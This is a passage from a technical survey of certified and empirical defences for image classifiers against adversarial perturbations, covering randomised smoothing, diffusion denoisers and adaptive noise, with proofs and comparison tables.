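2. Any picture it finds is within ε/2 of z, so it is within ε of x by the triangle inequality.
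3. D accepted that picture, so its label must be y.

A detector that is robust at 8/255 thus gives a classifier that is robust at 4/255, with no further training. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of it. Suppose an accepted input is within ε of x, whose label is y. The midpoint between the two is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint y because it is robust around x, so it must also label the accepted input y.

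However, the search may be infeasible. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a distance of 4/255 allows nine whole-number levels for each of the 3,072 values, which gives about 10^2931 candidates. Gradient descent examines only a tiny fraction of them and may miss every picture that D accepts. The proof does not limit the running time, so it cannot show that a practical purifier would work. It is still useful for checking detectors, because if a claimed detection rate implies a classifier far more robust than any known one, the detector was probably tested against a weak attack.

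### When computing power is limited

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study attackers and defenders with limited resources. The defender can either flag an attacked input (detection) or do extra work to answer it correctly (mitigation). They prove that, for classification, detection is possible if and only if mitigation is.

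A classifier defence that can mitigate can also detect, by computing the mitigated label and flagging the input if the ordinary classifier disagrees. If the two agree, the ordinary label is as reliable as the mitigated one. This comparison fails for generation, where two different outputs may both be correct. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generation task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Their result relies on several cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of a form of fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The equivalence between mitigation and detection still applies to a purifier in front of an image classifier, so the result for generation gives no reason to expect purification to succeed where detection fails.

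*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* reviews evidence that reasoning language models are more robust to many kinds of attack when they use more computation on each input. The exceptions include attacks that make the model reason less or divert its reasoning, much as an attacker can keep a purifier's noise estimate low. It also cites a later finding that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made the model robust to the attacked inputs.

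### Which assumptions real purifiers meet

Most purifiers work with a fixed base classifier that has little robustness of its own. Under the general argument, this kind of classifier has the most room for improvement. This fits the earlier results, in which ADP and DiffPure helped ordinary classifiers but DiffPure made robust ones worse. Diffusion purifiers also draw fresh noise for each input, so they can benefit from randomness as long as the attacker cannot predict the draws or keep resubmitting inputs.

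The condition for the sparsifying front end is much harder to meet on photographs. In the Haar basis, the simplest kind of wavelet, the broadest pattern for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture covers all 1,024 pixels with a weight of 1/32 each, so M is 32. With a budget of eight brightness levels, every kept coefficient would have to exceed 512. A coefficient for the finest detail cannot exceed 255, so the condition fails for any picture whose kept coefficients include one. A separate condition for each pattern would be less strict, but photographs also have many small non-zero coefficients, which the theory assumes are absent. Even when a perturbation does not change which coefficients are kept, the front end does not remove it if it is made of the kept patterns.

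Purifiers that search for a natural-looking picture resemble the classifier built from a detector, but their tests of what looks natural are not robust. Both SOAP's consistency loss and Defense-GAN's generator can accept misclassified pictures, as described earlier. PixelDefend searches up to 16/255 from the input, so against an attack of 8/255 the proof would need a detector robust at 24/255. A picture that PixelDefend's model rates as probable can also have the wrong label.

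## Certified guarantees for processing that depends on the input

PatchCleanser can guarantee a label, but only against changes confined to one small patch. Randomised smoothing gives a similar guarantee when the attacker can change every pixel, and it works with any base classifier. Its standard form is fixed, adding noise of the same strength to every picture. A defence can also adapt to each picture and keep the guarantee, but only at certain points in the process.

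### Randomised smoothing

A smoothed classifier labels a picture x in three steps:

1. Make many copies of x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every noisy copy with the base classifier f.
3. Return the most common label.

Suppose f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

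R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If p_B is 1 − p_A, the radius simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the radius is 0.64.

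The proof uses the worst-case classifier, the one that would lose the most "cat" votes when a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. For this classifier, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the "cat" copies from the rest. The boundary lies 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud, so the attacker has to shift the cloud by 1.28σ to bring "cat" down to half the votes. This radius is the largest that the probabilities alone can justify.

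Sampling also limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the copies harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet pictures. With σ = 0.25, they certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, and clean accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they certified at most 12% of pictures, using σ = 1, which lowered clean accuracy to 44%.

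These radii are small compared with the budgets in most tests of purifiers. DiffPure's noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17, so even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.65. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so smoothing cannot determine how robust DiffPure is at that budget.

### A denoiser after the noise

The theorem holds for any function f, even a random one, so f can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier, as *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) proposed. The denoiser adapts to the picture's content, but the radius formula stays the same. The denoiser receives only noisy copies, and the attacker can affect these only by shifting the centre of the noise, which the proof already covers.

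The guarantee depends on adding the noise before running the denoiser g. If g ran first, the radius would apply to the distance between g(x + δ) and g(x), which can exceed the attacker's budget, as it did for the two-pixel filter.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. For a chosen σ, their method finds the diffusion step whose noise level α satisfies (1 − α)/α = σ². It multiplies the noisy copy by √α to match the scale the diffusion model expects, then removes all the noise in one step. They found that classifiers were more accurate after this single step than after many. They suggest that all the available information about the picture is already present at the first step, and that later steps can only destroy some of it by adding fresh noise.

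They combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier and retrained neither. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The middle column takes the best earlier result at each radius from their comparison:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise alone, Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | Diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
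| 1.5 | 29.0% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19.0% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12.0% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

At a radius of 0.5, the diffusion version is 14 points ahead of the best earlier method, and its clean accuracy is 82.8%. At 3.0 it is 10 points behind.

The lead at small radii does not show that denoising is better than adding noise alone, because the classifiers also differ. Carlini and colleagues used a network with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on clean pictures, far stronger than a ResNet-50. A fairer comparison comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They ran the diffusion version on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, the network that Cohen and colleagues had used. The last row of the table gives the result that Carlini and colleagues reported with a vision transformer:

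| Method on CIFAR-10 | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone, ResNet-110 trained on noisy pictures | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Denoiser, ordinary ResNet-110 | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Denoiser, ResNet-110 fine-tuned on denoised pictures | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Noise alone, consistency training | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
| Denoiser, vision transformer | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |

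With the same network, the denoiser does about as well as training the classifier on noisy pictures. When both methods add better training, they again perform about equally up to a radius of 0.75, and the denoiser leads by 5 points at 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 500 pictures, so the 5-point lead is only slightly larger than the margin of error. Replacing the ResNet-110 with a vision transformer adds 18 points at a radius of 0.5, far more than the denoiser adds.

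Tests of DiffPure lacked this comparison with a fixed alternative, here a classifier trained on noisy pictures. The result suggests that the denoiser's main benefit is practical, because it lets the defender use a strong classifier that was not trained on noisy pictures. The result concerns certified accuracy, though, and the two systems could still differ under actual attacks.

### Improvements since 2022

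The denoiser never predicts the noise perfectly. If ε is the true noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ε̂ is the prediction, one denoising step returns

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The denoised picture that the classifier receives is slightly wrong, and the error tends to grow with the noise level σ. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned the classifier on such pictures, made with random noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead use a step like those in PGD to search for noise that makes the denoised picture especially hard to classify, and fine-tune on the result. The fine-tuning happens before deployment, so the certificate is still valid.

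On ImageNet, their method certifies 74% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, compared with 68% for ordinary fine-tuning and 62% for no fine-tuning. At a radius of 3.0, the figures are 29%, 22% and 13%. The ImageNet test used only 100 pictures, so a 6-point gain is six pictures. But their method was ahead at all six radii tested, and on CIFAR-10 it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.8 points at 0.5 and 3.8 points at 1.0.

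Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, claim a larger improvement on ImageNet, from 36.0% to 53.0% at a radius of 1.5. Their method denoises each noisy copy, adds a little more noise several times and takes a vote. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, warn that DiffSmooth's guarantee relies on much stronger assumptions than standard smoothing does, so the 53.0% is hard to compare with the other figures.

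*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a competing method with deterministic guarantees, criticises smoothing on two grounds. The first is that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. This seems a minor problem, because when all the noisy copies agree, doubling their number is enough to reduce the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million. The second objection, running time, is more serious. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying an ImageNet picture once takes 1.5 seconds, so certifying one picture with 10,000 copies would take about four hours.

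A defender who needs only a label can use far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues labelled an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, without a denoiser. Their procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also make it abstain often with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius.

### Choosing the noise strength from the input

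A picture near the classifier's decision boundary needs weak noise to keep its label, while one far from the boundary could tolerate strong noise and get a larger radius. A defence could therefore compute a noise level σ(x) for each picture, but the radius R = σ(x)Φ⁻¹(p_A) would be invalid because the proof assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ.

The radius formula can fail badly when σ depends on the input. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always has a length close to 27.7 when σ = 0.5 and 26.1 when σ = 0.47. Suppose the classifier f returns "cat" for any input more than 26.8 away from x, and "dog" otherwise. With σ = 0.5, f labels more than 99% of the noisy copies of x "cat", so the formula gives a radius of at least 1.16. But if a tiny perturbation of x lowers σ to 0.47, f labels only about 1% of the noisy copies "cat", and the prediction changes to "dog" within that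 radius.

No real network works this way, but the certificate uses only the vote counts, so it has to hold for every f that could produce them. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) concluded that several earlier methods that chose σ separately for each test image had reported invalid certificates. The standard radius is invalid for SSNI for the same reason.

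Súkeník and colleagues worked out how much σ may vary. Let σ₀ be the noise at x, σ₁ the noise at an attacked picture and N the number of coordinates. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀ and

σ₁/σ₀ < √( 1 − 2√( −ln(1 − p_A) / N ) ),

the votes at x cannot certify the attacked picture, however close the two pictures are. The smallest ratios that their slightly more exact bound allows are:

| Dataset | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
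|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

On ImageNet with p_A = 0.99, the noise level σ can fall by at most 0.5% anywhere within the certified radius. The true limit is stricter because the attacker also perturbs the image. The limit tightens in higher dimensions because the length of the noise vector varies less relative to its average, so a smaller change in σ is enough to separate noisy copies of the original image from those of the attacked image.

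Their sound version requires σ to change slowly:

|ln σ(x) − ln σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖₂.

With r = 0.01, σ can differ by at most about 1% between two pictures at a distance of 1. For each candidate radius, the method checks the highest and lowest values that σ could have at that distance. It certifies the largest radius at which neither value lets the attacker change the label.

The method sets σ from a picture's average distance to its 20 nearest training pictures, on the theory that isolated pictures lie further from the decision boundary. With r = 0.01, increasing this average from 5 to 10 raises σ by only about 5%. The method therefore has little room to adjust σ, which shows in the results. It certified more pictures than constant noise at low noise levels, mainly by easing the 3.8σ limit, but was generally worse at higher ones. Clean accuracy did not differ significantly. Numerical problems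 prevented the computation of certificates on ImageNet.

They suggest that a better rule for σ could help, since Euclidean distance between images is a poor measure of how their content differs. The dimension limit would still apply to a better rule if it changes only the strength of Gaussian noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes another proposal, in which the noise also has a non-zero average that depends on the input.

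### Adaptive Randomized Smoothing

The certified guarantee fails when the defence computes the noise level σ from the exact input. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by basing every choice on a noisy copy of the input. The noise limits how much an attacker can influence the choice, and the certificate accounts for that influence.

Their proof uses differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy output reveals about the data behind it. Suppose the defence takes k noisy looks at the picture, with noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, and each look may depend on the results of the earlier ones. If a perturbation changes each look, before noise, by no more than its own ℓ2 length, the certified radius is

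R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / ( 2√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²) ).

This is the ordinary radius for a single look with noise σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k². Adapting the later looks to the earlier ones therefore does not reduce the certified radius. If the looks differ only in their noise, averaging them with the best weights gives one picture with noise σ.

To defend an image classifier, Lyu and colleagues take two looks:

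1. Add noise of strength σ₁ to the picture.
2. Use a small network to turn this noisy copy into a mask w, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
3. Multiply the original picture by the mask and add noise of strength σ₂‖w‖₂/√d, where d is the number of coordinates.
4. Average the two looks, giving less noisy values more weight, and classify the result.

The defence repeats all four steps for every vote.

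Suppose the total noise budget is σ = 1 and the first look uses σ₁ = 2. Then 1/σ₂² = 1 − 1/4, so σ₂ is about 1.155. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and sets the rest to zero, ‖w‖₂/√d is 1/2, and the second look needs noise of about 0.577. Averaging the two looks lowers the noise on the kept pixels to about 0.555, compared with 1 in standard smoothing. The noise on the other pixels rises to 2, so the defence gains if the mask keeps the pixels that matter.

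The noise can be lower because masking reduces the ℓ2 length of an ℓ∞ attacker's perturbation. If a picture has 100 pixels and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most 1. After a mask that keeps 25 pixels, the length is at most 0.5, so half the noise gives the same protection. The theorem also covers ℓ2 attacks, but masking doesn't lower the noise needed against them. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can change only the 25 kept pixels, by 0.2 each, and the perturbation still has length 1 after masking.

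### Results with masks

Lyu and colleagues built a benchmark in which most of each picture is irrelevant. They placed CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs. Their comparison includes a fixed mask learned during training, which isolates the benefit of choosing the mask from the input. The table gives accuracy on unattacked pictures:

| Picture size | σ | Standard smoothing | Fixed mask | Adaptive mask |
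|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32, no background | 0.25 | 70.6% | 73.9% | 72.6% |
| 32×32, no background | 0.5 | 63.6% | 64.8% | 64.0% |
| 32×32, no background | 1.0 | 48.0% | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| 96×96 | 0.25 | 65.3% | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| 96×96 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 59.5% | 69.8% |
| 96×96 | 1.0 | 33.8% | 36.9% | 56.3% |

At 96×96 with σ = 1, the adaptive mask is 22.5 points ahead of standard smoothing and 15 points ahead of the strongest competitor, UniCR, which learns the shape of the noise during training and scored 41.3%. Without a background, the fixed mask did slightly better at the two lower noise levels. These figures come from 200 pictures and three training runs, so differences of one or two points mean little, but the gains on the largest pictures are clear.

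The benchmark favours the adaptive mask by design, since a fixed mask cannot follow a picture whose position changes. A more realistic test used photographs of faces, and the task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open. Random cropping changed the mouth's position. With σ = 0.5, the adaptive mask raised certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 from 45.0% to 79.3%. The fixed mask learned to keep almost everything and did about as well as standard smoothing.

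The gains were small on ordinary ImageNet pictures. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.001 rose from 48.9% to 50.5%. With σ = 1, it rose from 21.7% to 23.1% at a radius of 0.005. This test did not include a fixed mask, so the gains may come partly from the extra network.

The certified radii are also small. A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, less than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store. The radius of 0.004 in the face test is about one level, whereas a typical CIFAR-10 attack can change pixels by up to eight. The adaptive mask also raises the time to certify a CIFAR-10 picture from 12 to 26 seconds.

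### Certifying guided diffusion

Shpilevskiy and colleagues extended the method to ℓ2 attacks by taking many looks during diffusion. Their defence starts from pure noise. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean picture, and the defence mixes in the input:

new prediction = (1 − s) · (predicted picture) + s · (input).

The defence uses an s of 0.8 or 0.9. It then adds noise before the next step, so each use of the input becomes another noisy observation of it. GDMP and NADD also pull the denoised image towards the input, but they provide no certificate.

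Each use of the input adds a privacy loss that depends on how much noise the model adds, which varies with the input and is not known in advance. A rule called a privacy filter adds up this loss for each pixel and stops the defence from using the input before the total exceeds 1/σ². The defence can then finish denoising without affecting the certificate, because it no longer uses the input.

They tested 250 ImageNet pictures, all with the same pretrained diffusion model and classifier. The table gives the share of pictures that each method labels correctly and certifies at some radius above zero. DensePure adds noise once, runs several denoising steps and votes over five denoised versions of each noisy copy:

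| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising, Carlini and colleagues | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Guided diffusion, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| Guided diffusion, one-step finish | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

Guided diffusion beats one-step denoising at the two higher noise levels, but its lead over DensePure is only two or three images. DensePure uses the input only once, with fixed noise, so these results give little evidence that using the input repeatedly and adaptively improves certified accuracy. The version with a one-step finish provides stronger evidence, because it beats the method of Carlini and colleagues by 11 to 16 images at the higher noise levels without extra voting.

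The published pseudocode also doesn't match the proof. The proof limits total use of the input to 1/σ², but the pseudocode starts with an allowance of 1/σ. The two are equal at σ = 1, but at σ = 1.5 and 2.0 the pseudocode would allow more use of the input than the certificate covers. This may be only a misprint, but those are the noise levels at which guided diffusion appears to help, so the code is worth checking before relying on the results.
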